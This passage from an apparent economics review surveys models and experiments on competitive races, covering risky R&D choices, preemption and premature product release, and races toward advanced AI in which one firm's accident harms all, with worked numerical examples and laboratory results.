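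Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that competition often leads firms to take more risk than is best for society, because part of what a firm gains by gambling comes from its rival. In the earlier example adapted from their paper, one of two level firms widens its range of quality from between 4 and 5 to between 3 and 6. If the winner's prize equals the quality of its result, this raises the firm's expected prize by 0.28. The expected quality of the better result rises by only 0.22, and the other 0.06 is the rival's loss. If the riskier method cost an extra 0.25, the firm would still choose it, although the extra cost would exceed the benefit to society.

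Their result requires that very good outcomes not be too rare. Formally, if f(x) is the probability density of a result of quality x, then x·f(x) must increase with x. They also assume that the winner receives the full value of its result to society. Without that assumption, the answer can reverse. Suppose the winner can collect at most 5, however good its result. The gamble then raises the firm's expected prize by only 0.11, half of what society gains. If the gamble cost 0.15, the firm would turn it down even though society would want the firm to take it.

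Other models also disagree about whether the market favors research that is too risky or too safe. *Is the market biased against risky R&D?* (de Meza and Klette, 1986) shows that in a winner-take-all patent race with symmetrically distributed invention times, the market cannot choose safer research than is socially optimal and may choose riskier research. This contradicted an earlier result by Dasgupta and Stiglitz. *Closed-loop equilibrium in a multi-stage innovation race* (Judd, 2003) similarly finds that firms put relatively too much money into risky projects when a race has several stages and each firm can divide its money between projects. Judd solved the model with an approximation that works when the prize is small, so the result is less secure for the large prizes that attract the most intense races.

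By contrast, *Bias in Market Research-and-Development Portfolios* (Cabral, 1994) finds that competition leads firms to take too little risk from society's point of view, because firms' gains from research differ from society's. *R&D Portfolio and Market Structure* (Kwon, 2010) also finds a bias away from risky research, in a model where firms compete for several patents at once. These firms can move resources to a safer project, which a firm racing for a single prize cannot do.

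Firms racing for one prize are therefore more likely to take too much risk when the winner captures most of the value it creates. Even in Kwon's model, where firms avoid risky research overall, they devote a larger share of their resources to it as the market becomes more competitive.

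## Why firms release work before it is ready

A firm in a race can also take a risk by releasing its work too soon. Once it has something that works, it can release it immediately or keep testing and improving it, at the risk that a rival releases first. Economists call this kind of contest a preemption game, in which each competitor chooses only when to act and gains an advantage by acting first. These models describe corner-cutting more closely than models of effort or research methods do.

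### How a rival brings the launch forward

The standard model comes from *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985), in which firms decide when to adopt a technology that gets cheaper to adopt over time.

In an invented example, two firms can each launch a product in a market that will disappear in 12 years. Launching in year t costs (12 − t)² million dollars, so the cost falls from $144 million today to nothing at the end. A firm earns $14 million a year while it is the only seller and $8 million a year once both are selling. Whichever firm launches second does best to wait until year 8, when it pays $16 million for four years of shared sales worth $32 million. The first firm's profit depends on its launch date (all amounts in millions of dollars):

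| Year of first launch | Cost to first firm | Sales of first firm | Profit of first firm | Profit of second firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 49 | 74 | 25 | 16 |
| 4 | 64 | 88 | 24 | 16 |
| 3 | 81 | 102 | 21 | 16 |
| 2 | 100 | 116 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 121 | 130 | 9 | 16 |

A firm that was sure of going first would launch in year 5. But its rival would rather launch slightly earlier and earn almost 25 than follow and earn 16. The first firm can foresee this and move earlier still. This incentive to move earlier ends only at year 2, when going first is worth no more than going second, a result called rent equalization. So the threat of preemption brings the first launch forward by three years.

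Fudenberg and Tirole show that the threat of preemption equalizes profits with two firms, but not in general with more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) points out that the launch date would stay the same if launching risked a disaster that hurt both firms equally, because the loss cancels out when a firm compares going first with going second.

Firms rush to launch only if launching first is worth more than launching second. *Better Late than Early* (Dutta, Lach and Rustichini, 1993) models a product that keeps improving, so the second firm can sell a better one. If launching second were worth 30 in the example instead of 16, neither firm would want to preempt the other. One would launch in year 5 and the other would keep developing its product. In the paper's illustrative market, this happens if customers differ enough in how much they care about quality, because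 the two products then compete less directly.

### How long to keep improving

In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, each firm knows that its rival is ready to move. Researchers often don't know whether they have a rival. *Researcher's Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti, 2015) studies this case. Each researcher has a breakthrough at a random time, keeps it secret, and decides how long to let it mature before disclosing it. Whoever discloses first takes the whole reward, which is larger if the work is more mature.

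Their examples include a software company checking for bugs and a drug company deciding how many tests to run before submitting a drug for approval. They also mention Charles Darwin, who hesitated in 1856 between writing a full account of his theory of evolution and publishing a short paper to secure priority. He settled on a short sketch in 1858, after he read a manuscript from Alfred Russel Wallace and realized he was about to lose priority.

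A simple case shows how the trade-off works. Let the quality of the work after m years of maturing be

Q(m) = 1 − e⁻ᵐ,

which starts at 0 and approaches 1, with each extra year adding less than the one before. The reward equals the quality at release, and a rival releases first at a constant hazard rate of h per year. Waiting a little longer raises the reward at a rate of Q′(m), but risks losing the whole of Q(m) at a rate of h. The best time to stop is when the two are equal:

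Q′(m)/Q(m) = h.

Here Q′(m) is e⁻ᵐ, which equals 1 − Q. The condition becomes 1 − Q = hQ, so the quality at release is 1/(1 + h).

| Rival's hazard rate per year | Years of maturing | Quality at release | Chance that the rival releases first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 2.40 | 0.91 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 56% |

In equilibrium, a researcher's hazard rate of being preempted equals the rate at which the rival has breakthroughs. If the rival lets every idea mature for the same length of time, its disclosures come later than its breakthroughs but at the same rate.

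The hazard rate rises in proportion to the number of rivals. If each rival adds 0.5 to the rate, released quality falls from 0.67 with one rival to 0.50 with two and 0.33 with four. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein have tested this trade-off in protein research.

Firms skip the work they would have done last. At a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, a firm stops when another month of work would raise the project's value by 0.8% and carry a 0.8% risk of losing all of it to the rival. Earlier in the project, a month's work added much more value, so the same risk was worth taking. Final tests are therefore the most likely work to be skipped, even if the threat from the rival never changes.

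How much work a firm skips also depends on how much the prize grows with quality. If the reward grew with the square of quality, released quality at a hazard rate of 2 would be 0.50 instead of 0.33. If the prize were fixed, the firm would release as soon as its work met the minimum standard. Similarly, if buyers can't see that a product is unsafe, making it safer adds little to the reward, so fear of a rival easily outweighs that gain.

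A consolation prize also raises the quality of the work firms release. If a losing firm still received 0.2, quality at release would rise to 0.47 with a hazard rate of 2. Bobtcheff and colleagues reach the same conclusion about second-tier journals, which give researchers who lose a race somewhere to publish.

Bobtcheff and colleagues compare two competitors of unequal ability, a "hare" with frequent breakthroughs and a "tortoise" with fewer. The hare lets its ideas mature for longer because its rival is less of a threat. The difference is small for early breakthroughs and grows with time, as the hare becomes more patient and the tortoise hastier. This suggests that the weaker competitor will cut more corners late in a race, although "weaker" here means having fewer ideas, not being behind on a project that both can see.

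Impatience, unlike fear of a rival, can delay the release of work. When immature papers take longer to get through review, a researcher who urgently needs a publication may spend longer polishing a paper before submitting it. Bobtcheff and colleagues suggest that researchers without tenure may therefore submit papers in a more finished state than tenured researchers do.

### Does the threat grow near the finish?

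If a rival that has not yet released is equally likely to do so at any moment (a constant hazard rate), a firm that has its breakthrough late in the race releases work of the same quality as one that has it early. Firms therefore cut the most corners near the finish only if they think a rival is more likely to release then.

Suppose a firm has spent a year improving its work while its rival's hazard rate was 0.1. Its quality is 0.63, and it plans to continue for another 1.4 years. If the hazard rate now rises to 2 and stays there, the firm should release immediately. Its quality is growing at 58% a year, which justified waiting at the old hazard rate but doesn't at the new one. A rival's test flight or a rumor of its launch date could therefore prompt a release even though nothing about the firm's own project has changed.

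Bobtcheff and colleagues show that released work becomes less mature over time if breakthroughs become more frequent, unless later ideas also gain more from maturing. Breakthroughs could become more frequent in a field where new tools make discoveries easier for everyone.

The fear of being beaten to a patent can also grow when nobody's research speeds up. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011), two firms pay to keep researching, and the value of each firm's invention rises in random jumps that its rival can't see. A firm files for a patent once its invention is worth more than a threshold. As time passes without a rival patent, each firm thinks its rival is more likely to be close to filing. Waiting then seems riskier, so the firm lowers its threshold.

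For example, suppose that research costs $600,000 a year and produces an average of one improvement a year, with an average value of $1 million (small improvements are more common than large ones). The loser gets nothing, and the interest rate is 10%. Under Hopenhayn and Squintani's equations, the threshold is about $635,000 at the start and $364,000 late in the race. At first, the rival will file only if its next improvement is large, so the hazard rate is about 0.53 a year. Later, almost any improvement would be enough, and the hazard rate approaches 1. This is the clearest case in these models of firms settling for less as a race goes on, though the cause is elapsed time rather than visible progress towards a finish.

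If both firms could see each other's progress, they would not wait for this fear to build up. Each would file early to beat the other, and the standard would start at its late-race level or below. Secrecy therefore slows disclosure and leads to more valuable patents, whereas leaks and industrial espionage speed up filing. Stronger patents can speed up or delay filing, because they raise the value of both filing now and waiting for a better invention. Hopenhayn and Squintani find that stronger patents delay filing if research is expensive relative to the cost of developing the invention afterwards.

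Other assumptions about secrecy give different patterns over time. In Bobtcheff and Mariotti's *Potential competition in preemption games* (2012), rivals enter at secret, random times, and the intensity of competition does not steadily rise or fall. Secrecy about test results can also make firms more careful. *Negative results in science* (Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, 2021) considers two firms that receive separate evidence about the same risky project. A firm about to invest first recognizes that its rival may have held back because of bad results, so it gathers more evidence and invests later.

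A firm that already feels confident may instead release its work early for fear that a rival will move first. In *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption* (2022), players can keep checking whether a risky action is a mistake or take it immediately. Fear of preemption makes fairly optimistic players act sooner and skip checks that might have changed their minds.

### When both firms wait

Rivalry can also delay a race. In Weeds (2000), *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, two firms decide when to start research on the same patent. Each must pay a fixed sum to start, which it can't recover, and the patent's value rises and falls unpredictably. Even a lone firm would wait until the patent was worth much more than the break-even amount, in case its value fell again.

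The firm that starts first may win before its rival begins. But once it starts, the rival could lose the patent at any moment and so may start quickly too. If the head start would be too short to be worthwhile, both firms may wait longer than a lone firm would, because each expects the other to start as soon as it does. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack until one breaks away and the sprint begins.

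The table applies her equations to firms that pay $10 million to start, with an interest rate of 5% and no trend in the patent's value. Volatility measures how much that value typically changes in a year. The last two columns give the patent value, in millions of dollars, at which firms start.

| Volatility | Hazard rate of each active firm | Lone firm starts at | Two rival firms start at |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
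| 20% | 0.1 | 28 | 17 and 36 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 64 | 107 (both together) |
| 50% | 1 | 45 | 11 and 29 |

When the patent's value is fairly steady, one firm starts research well before a firm with no rival would. Waiting is more valuable when the patent's value is volatile, so both firms hold back until the patent is worth $107 million. If research succeeds ten times as fast, the firm that starts first is much more likely to win before the other responds, so one firm again starts early.

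The joint start is also wasteful, because rivals begin the first project too late and then run both at once. With 50% volatility and a hazard rate of 0.1, two cooperating firms would begin one project when the patent was worth $69 million and delay the second until the patent was worth $182 million.

Mutual delay is fragile, however. The same case has another equilibrium, in which one firm starts at $25 million and the other at $60 million, only because each fears that the other will go first. Weeds considers this equilibrium less plausible because both firms do worse in it, but avoiding it requires each firm to trust the other to wait.

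The late sprint in this model begins when the prize becomes valuable enough for firms to start the research, not when the research is almost complete, as people usually expect. Firms in the model can't choose the quality of their work, so they sprint by increasing effort rather than cutting corners. The sprint could still lead to corner-cutting if the firms later had to decide when to release their work, because each would then have an active rival to fear.

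Firms are more likely to move early when a head start gives them a good chance of winning before rivals can respond, and more likely to wait when the prize is uncertain or a rival would respond at once. Weeds finds that a higher interest rate also favors waiting, because firms gain more by postponing the cost of research. Stańczak and Struski (2026), in *A Reverse War of Attrition*, cite a 2000 model by Hoppe in which a race to adopt a technology becomes a waiting game if the technology is likely enough to be unprofitable, since the second firm can learn from the first one's mistake. They add that a firm may wait because its old product still earns money.

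The cost of a release also affects its timing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) models two firms that choose when to release new AI models. If a release costs less than 1% of annual revenue, a firm typically follows its rival's release within one or two months. If it costs 4% to 6%, the typical gap is five or six months.

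## Races in which one competitor's accident harms everyone

In the preemption models, a firm that releases its work too early mainly hurts itself, because it earns a smaller reward. With some technologies, it could also cause a shared disaster, which is an accident caused by one competitor that harms all of them. Most models of races with this danger are about advanced AI, because some researchers fear that a powerful system with goals its makers did not intend could cause global damage.

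When one firm's accident harms everyone, cutting corners becomes more attractive to each firm than is good for society, because other people bear part of the harm. But a firm that loses the race can still be hurt by the winner's accident, so it has to care how careful the winner is.

### How a lead pays for safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a less capable team can win by taking fewer precautions. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

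Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e measures how much it dislikes losing. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity. It ranges from 0, when a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, when losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, since that is its chance of success. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore holds back as long as

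s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing the race, so it sets its safety level to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), or to 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses a safety level of 0.6 and causes a disaster 40% of the time. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, which means that losing is as bad as a disaster, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time.

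In this model the leader always wins, so only the leader can cause a disaster, but it reduces its precautions only because the follower could otherwise overtake it. If the teams are level, each keeps reducing its precautions to get ahead of the other until neither takes any and disaster is certain. This prediction is extreme because, in the model, even a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race.

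What teams know about each other also matters. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum. A higher maximum makes capability more important relative to corner-cutting, which can raise a team's score by at most 1.

| Teams | Maximum capability | Enmity | Disaster risk if teams know no capabilities | Disaster risk if each knows only its own | Disaster risk if all know everyone's |
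| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if that capability is low, so the winner will have cut corners only when every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner cuts corners whenever the top two teams are close, even if both are very capable.

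Each team chooses only once, so the model cannot show whether risk rises over time. But it links danger to the gap between the teams, so a race would become more dangerous if the gap narrowed and safer if the leader pulled away.

### When the follower gambles with everyone's safety

Followers in that model threaten to cut corners but never win by doing so. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), by contrast, presents a model in which a follower state may deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safe.

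A simplified example shows when this is worthwhile. Suppose that the leader will soon win safely unless the follower acts. The follower can rush out an untested version that wins with probability p, causes a disaster with probability d, and otherwise does nothing. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1. Holding back is worth −e, while gambling is worth −d − (1 − p − d)e. The follower therefore gambles if

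e > d/(p + d).

If e is 0.6 and d is 0.2, a follower whose rushed version has a 30% chance of winning should gamble, because e is above its threshold of 0.4. A follower with a 5% chance should not, because its threshold is 0.8 and it would be risking a disaster for a small chance of winning.

If the stronger follower catches up and has an even chance of winning when both sides are careful, its expected loss from holding back falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The same gamble would give it an expected loss of 0.35, so it no longer wants to take it. The weaker follower could change in the opposite direction. If catching up gave it a version of the gamble with a 60% chance of winning, its expected loss from gambling would be only 0.26, and it would start gambling just as the race became close.

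Stafford and colleagues find that the shared risk can either fall or rise when the follower catches up. If the competitors are highly hostile and the follower is not far behind in capability, the follower cuts corners while it is behind, and the risk falls if it catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, it uses the risky technology only if it catches up. Armstrong's result that a smaller gap means more danger therefore doesn't hold in general, because a desperate follower can be more dangerous than two evenly matched rivals.

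Making a technology safer can backfire if nobody was going to use its riskiest version, according to the same paper. In the example, a follower with a 10% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster holds back because its threshold is 0.67. If engineers cut the chance of disaster to 12%, the threshold falls to 0.55 and the follower gambles, so the safety improvement raises the risk of disaster from zero to 12%. A further improvement would reduce that risk, since the follower is already gambling.

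### More competitors and less safety

Precautions take money and researchers that firms could have used to move faster. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and precautions as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

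The model also has a critical market size, the number of firms above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative. Firms race even when there are more of them than this.

Suppose a safe success is worth 50 to the winner and a disaster costs every firm 100. If the winner has an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of disaster, winning is worth 20 on average. If competition lowers the chance of success to 60%, winning is worth −10. A firm would still rather win than lose to a rival with the same 60% chance, because losing is worth −40, with no prize and the same risk of disaster. The critical market size in this example is the number of firms at which the chance of success falls to two thirds, where winning is worth nothing on average.

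Dziuda gives the same explanation in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*: a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well join and hope to win. The researchers think this helps explain why some leaders of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner in the model, but the effect on danger reverses at the critical market size. With few firms, extra resources can make AGI safer because each firm can put more into safety as well as speed.

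### Why the size of the disaster can drop out

In the last example, a firm is better off by 30 if it wins than if a rival does, which is the 60% chance of success multiplied by the prize of 50. The cost of a disaster doesn't affect this difference, because the firm faces the same expected loss whoever wins. It would still be 30 if a disaster cost 1,000 instead of 100.

David Tan applies this argument to the timing of a launch in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which he revised in May 2026. Two players can each deploy AGI, at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π, in which case it is worth V to whoever deployed it. Otherwise, it causes a disaster that costs each player D. If the loser of the race gets no share of the prize, the two payoffs are:

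- deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- letting the rival deploy first: −(1 − π)D

The disaster term cancels out, so deploying first is better once V exceeds I/π, however large D is.

With a deployment cost of 8 and an 80% chance of success, this gives:

| Cost of a disaster to each player | Value of AGI at which players deploy | Value at which the first player breaks even | Value at which the two players together break even |
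| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 10 | 35 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 260 | 510 |

When a disaster does 100 units of harm and AGI is worth 20, deploying first is worth −12 and letting the rival deploy first is worth −20. Each player therefore tries to deploy first, although both would be better off if nobody deployed. Tan calls the range between 10 and 35 the "suicide region". A worse disaster widens this range but doesn't change when players deploy.

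Fear of disaster can even make players deploy sooner if each thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player believes it has an 80% chance of success and its rival has a 75% chance. It then believes that going first reduces the chance of a disaster by five percentage points. With a disaster cost of 100, it will deploy once AGI is worth 3.75 instead of 10, and a higher disaster cost would lower this threshold further.

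The cancellation depends on what a player expects to happen if it holds back. Tan compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. Holding back is then worth about 0, so the loss from a disaster counts only against striking. With the numbers in the table and a disaster loss of 100, a player would need a prize of 35 to strike. But in the AGI race, Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default.

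Tan also compares going first and going second at a single moment. In his model, AGI becomes safer the longer players spend on safety research, so a delay by both would reduce the danger. He leaves the value of waiting to future work, so the model shows why a player would rather deploy first than second, but it does not rule out that both players would do better by waiting.

### Why firms might stop together

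At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) open *Racing to Ruin* with this remark and ask when firms with such preferences would stop.

In the main model, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that stops cannot restart. Each firm's profits grow with its own progress and shrink with its rival's. While either firm continues, a disaster could permanently wipe out both firms' profits, with a hazard rate that depends on how advanced the leading technology is. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends and they can keep earning from what they have built.

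Once its rival has stopped, a firm that carries on a little longer raises all its future profits by some proportion but risks losing them all. It should therefore stop when the hazard rate reaches the proportional growth rate of its profits. The interest rate doesn't matter, because it affects the value of the potential gain and loss equally.

For example, let a firm's yearly profit be

exp(0.2t − 0.1u),

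where t is the number of years it has spent developing the technology and u is the number its rival has spent. These profits are separable, meaning that the firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 20% a year no matter what its rival has done. If the hazard rate is 0.02t, continuing in year 5 adds 20% a year to profits at a risk of 10% a year, which is worthwhile. In year 12, it would add the same 20% at a risk of 24%. The firm should stop when

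0.2 = 0.02t, so t = 10.

Now suppose both firms are still active in year 10, and each sees immediately if the other stops. If one stops, the other is in the position just described, so it stops too. Each firm therefore knows that it can end the race by stopping, and that continuing together would make both worse off. Stopping before year 10 would not end the race. If one firm stopped in year 8, its rival would continue alone until year 10. Both firms therefore stop in year 10, the same year that a firm that never had a rival would stop.

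By year 10, the chance that a disaster has already happened is 63%. If the firms could make a binding agreement to stop together, they would choose year 5, when the chance is 22%. Joint progress raises each firm's profits by only 10% a year, because the rival's progress cancels half of what each firm gains from its own. Competition therefore takes the firms well past year 5, though no further than a monopolist would go.

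When profits are not separable, competing firms can also continue longer than a monopolist would. Suppose the firms compete for shares of a market, and a one-year lead raises a firm's share from 50% to 55%. The value of the market to a firm still grows at 20% a year with its own technology. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, a monopolist would now stop in year 11, while two level firms might continue until year 15, because an active rival gives each firm a stronger reason to keep going. In every equilibrium, the more advanced firm stops between year 11 and year 15.

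### Will a rival stop too?

These papers disagree mainly because they differ on how a rival reacts when a firm holds back. In year 12 of the separable example, a firm that stops gives up profit growth of 20% a year. If its rival then stops as well, this removes a hazard of 24% a year, so stopping is worthwhile. If its rival would continue regardless, the firm gives up its growth without reducing the hazard. The hazard is then 24% whether or not the firm stops, so it cancels out of the decision, as it does in Tan's model.

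When AGI is worth 20 in Tan's example, a player whose rival deploys gets −12 by deploying too and −20 by holding back, so it deploys. If holding back reliably led the rival to hold back too, the choice would be between −12 and 0, and neither would deploy. Tan cites a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a disaster would exceed the advantage of moving first.

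When one firm stops, its rival will stop too only if it learns of this in time. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster strikes. Doubts about a rival's rationality can have the same effect. The rival must also be content with what it has. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that stops still earns profits, so it has something to protect. In Tan's winner-take-all race, a player that never deploys has nothing, and if AGI were worth more than 35, a player would deploy even if its rival had promised to hold back.

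Risk-taking also depends on whether the danger comes gradually or all at once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms take many small steps, each carrying a little more risk, and a firm can respond to its rival between steps. In Tan's model, players face one decisive act, after which it is too late to respond. A long programme of visible improvements more closely resembles the first case, and the release of a finished system that would settle the race the second. Firms could therefore show restraint for years and still rush the last step. Tan expects something similar even when players can monitor each other well, because a follower that sees its rival about to deploy might release an unsafe system first in self-defence.

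### Racing and pacing

Firms can often slow down or pause instead of going at full speed or stopping permanently. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let each firm choose any speed from 0 to 1 and change it at any time. Safety research advances separately at a fixed speed g, which is slower than a firm's top speed. A disaster can happen only while the more advanced firm's technology is above the level that safety research can handle. During that time, it can happen even if both firms have paused, and the hazard rate may grow with the size of the gap.

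The paper studies two equilibria of this game. In the racing equilibrium, both firms always go at full speed. In the pacing equilibrium, firms that are level and have reached the safety limit advance only as fast as the limit does. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up, and the leader may slow down to let it. Once level, they move together.

Suppose again that a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20% per unit and its rival's progress lowers them by 10%. Let safety research move at half of full speed, and let the hazard rate be the same at any point above the safety limit. Three ranges of this hazard rate give different results:

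- **Below 5% a year, pacing cannot last.** If both firms race instead of pacing, the technology advances by an extra half unit a year, and each firm's profits grow by an extra 5% a year. That is worth more than the danger costs.
- **Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both equilibria.** Both firms would be better off pacing, but neither wants to slow down if its rival is sure to race.
- **Above 10%, racing is no longer an equilibrium.** A leader at the safety limit that slows down loses 10% a year in profit growth while avoiding a greater danger, so it would slow down for a while even if its rival kept racing.

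In the middle range, whether the firms race depends on what each expects the other to do. With a hazard rate of 8% and an interest rate of 15%, each firm is worth 10 times its current yearly profit if both pace, and 7.7 times if both race. Yet a firm that slowed down while level with a racing rival would not reduce the danger, because the rival would still push the technology past the safety limit.

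A leader that slows down can make the world safer for a while but may end up worse off itself. In one numerical example from the paper, a leader slows down until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. If the rival were instead willing to pace after catching up, slowing down would be the leader's best choice. The same difference in expectations separates Tan's result from *Racing to Ruin*, except that here either expectation can be correct in the same race.

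Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms give up less by staying within the limit. If safety research moved at three quarters of full speed in the example, the boundaries would fall from 5% and 10% to 2.5% and 5%, and racing would no longer be an equilibrium at a hazard rate of 8%. Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices.

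Even firms that are willing to pace may keep racing if the technology has already gone too far beyond the safety limit. At the original speed of safety research, with the same 8% hazard rate, level firms would pause if safety research could catch up within about 2.3 years. If it needed longer, they would race on, because during a pause they would lose too much growth and still be exposed to disaster. Firms that put off slowing down can therefore reach a point where neither wants to, even though the danger is at least as great as when they could have paced. The model assumes that both firms know exactly where the safety limit is, which makes this point easier to avoid than in a real race.

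## What laboratory races, sport and fund management show

In a laboratory, economists can set how far apart two competitors are and how many steps they have left, then watch how they respond. Nobody can do this with real research teams, but the laboratory prizes are only small amounts of cash. Sport offers higher stakes and a public record of the score. Weightlifters also have to announce the weight they will attempt before each lift, which shows how much risk they are taking.

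### Patent races in the laboratory

Zizzo found that leaders did not outspend close followers. Tied players in the experiment invested more when they were nearer the end, as Harris and Vickers's model predicts. But investment rose with progress in general, for reasons the experiment did not explain, so the increase may have had nothing to do with the players being tied. Players who invest heavily also tend to get further, so the investment may have caused the progress rather than the reverse. The gap between players mostly did not affect investment as predicted, and the leader did not end up racing almost alone when the gap widened.

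*Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) varied the distance to the finish directly. In each round of the game, two players chose whether to add 0, 1 or 2 points to their knowledge, at a cost of 0, 0.2 or 0.8. If both added points, each received an extra point for free, to represent knowledge leaking between rivals. The first to reach 16 points won a prize of 20 (worth 5 Canadian dollars), and players who reached 16 in the same round split the prize.

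In theory, level players should always add 2 points a round. A follower two or more points behind should quit, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model, and the leader should then add 1 point a round until the finish. The distance to the finish should make no difference. To test this, the researchers used long races, in which players started with 0 to 4 points, and short races, in which they started with 8 to 12. Each of the 94 participants played five races of each kind, and about half played the long races first.

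Effort was highest when players were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers, as the theory predicts. It was also higher in short races, at an average of 1.34 points a round against 1.19 in long ones. That difference depends on experience, though:

| Position | First five races: long | First five races: short | Last five races: long | Last five races: short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
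| Level | 1.63 | 1.67 | 1.68 | 1.85 |
| Leader | 1.58 | 1.47 | 1.36 | 1.62 |
| Follower | 1.10 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| All positions | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.03 | 1.38 |

New players tried about equally hard whatever the length of the race. Experienced players tried harder in short races than in long ones, whatever their position. The difference was biggest among followers, many of whom had apparently learned to give up in long races. These results compare different groups of people and average over whole races, so they don't show whether the same player tries harder as the finish nears.

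Followers still persisted more than they should have. They rarely gained from it, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

Cooperation may also break down near the end of a race. Kassab and Xie describe a 2005 experiment by Silipo in which players could choose to do their research jointly. Players who started level were more likely to cooperate at first, but they stopped as they approached the finish.

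Those experiments measured effort or cooperation. *Public Leaderboard Feedback in Sampling Competition* (Hudja, Roberson and Rosokha, 2022) came a little closer to measuring risk-taking, because each attempt to innovate was a gamble. Pairs of students at Purdue University had ten periods in which to produce the best innovation. In each period, a student could pay $1 for a random score, which averaged 8 but was usually low and occasionally very high. The student with the best score at the end won $10. In half of the contests, a leaderboard showed the best score so far, so both players knew who was ahead.

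A new draw beats a leading score of s with probability exp(−s/8). If the leader has stopped, the follower should therefore pay $1 in the last period for a chance of $10 as long as s is below 18.4. The leader wins without drawing again unless the follower beats its score, so it should draw in the last period only if its score is below 6.4. The table shows how often players drew when there was a leaderboard, with the theoretical prediction in brackets.

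| Player | Best score so far | Period 2 | Period 6 | Period 10 (last) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leader | 15 or less | 61% (59%) | 21% (4%) | 20% (0%) |
| Leader | Above 15 | 15% (0%) | 4% (0%) | 6% (0%) |
| Follower | 15 or less | 70% (59%) | 48% (55%) | 63% (100%) |
| Follower | Above 15 | 56% (8%) | 37% (26%) | 39% (21%) |

Followers who faced a beatable score drew more often in the last period than in the sixth, but the increase was much smaller than predicted. Against high scores, the rate hardly changed. When the researchers allowed for the score, followers were about as willing to draw late in the contest as early on, while leaders became less willing. They repeated the experiment with 172 new students, four to a contest, and found broadly similar behavior, except that followers became slightly less willing to draw as time passed.

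Players could choose only whether to gamble again, not between a gamble and a steadier method. The leaderboard also discouraged some gambling. In two-player contests, it cut the average number of draws from 8.5 to 7.5, and winning scores were lower.

### A race between safe and unsafe development

None of these players could cut corners, but participants in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) could. The study analyzed the choices of 338 people recruited online, each playing a company in a race against one other company.

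In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more straight away. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100, or half of that in a tie. But a winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything, including earlier earnings. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

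The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected each person's attitude to risk, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. (They added the 10% group later.)

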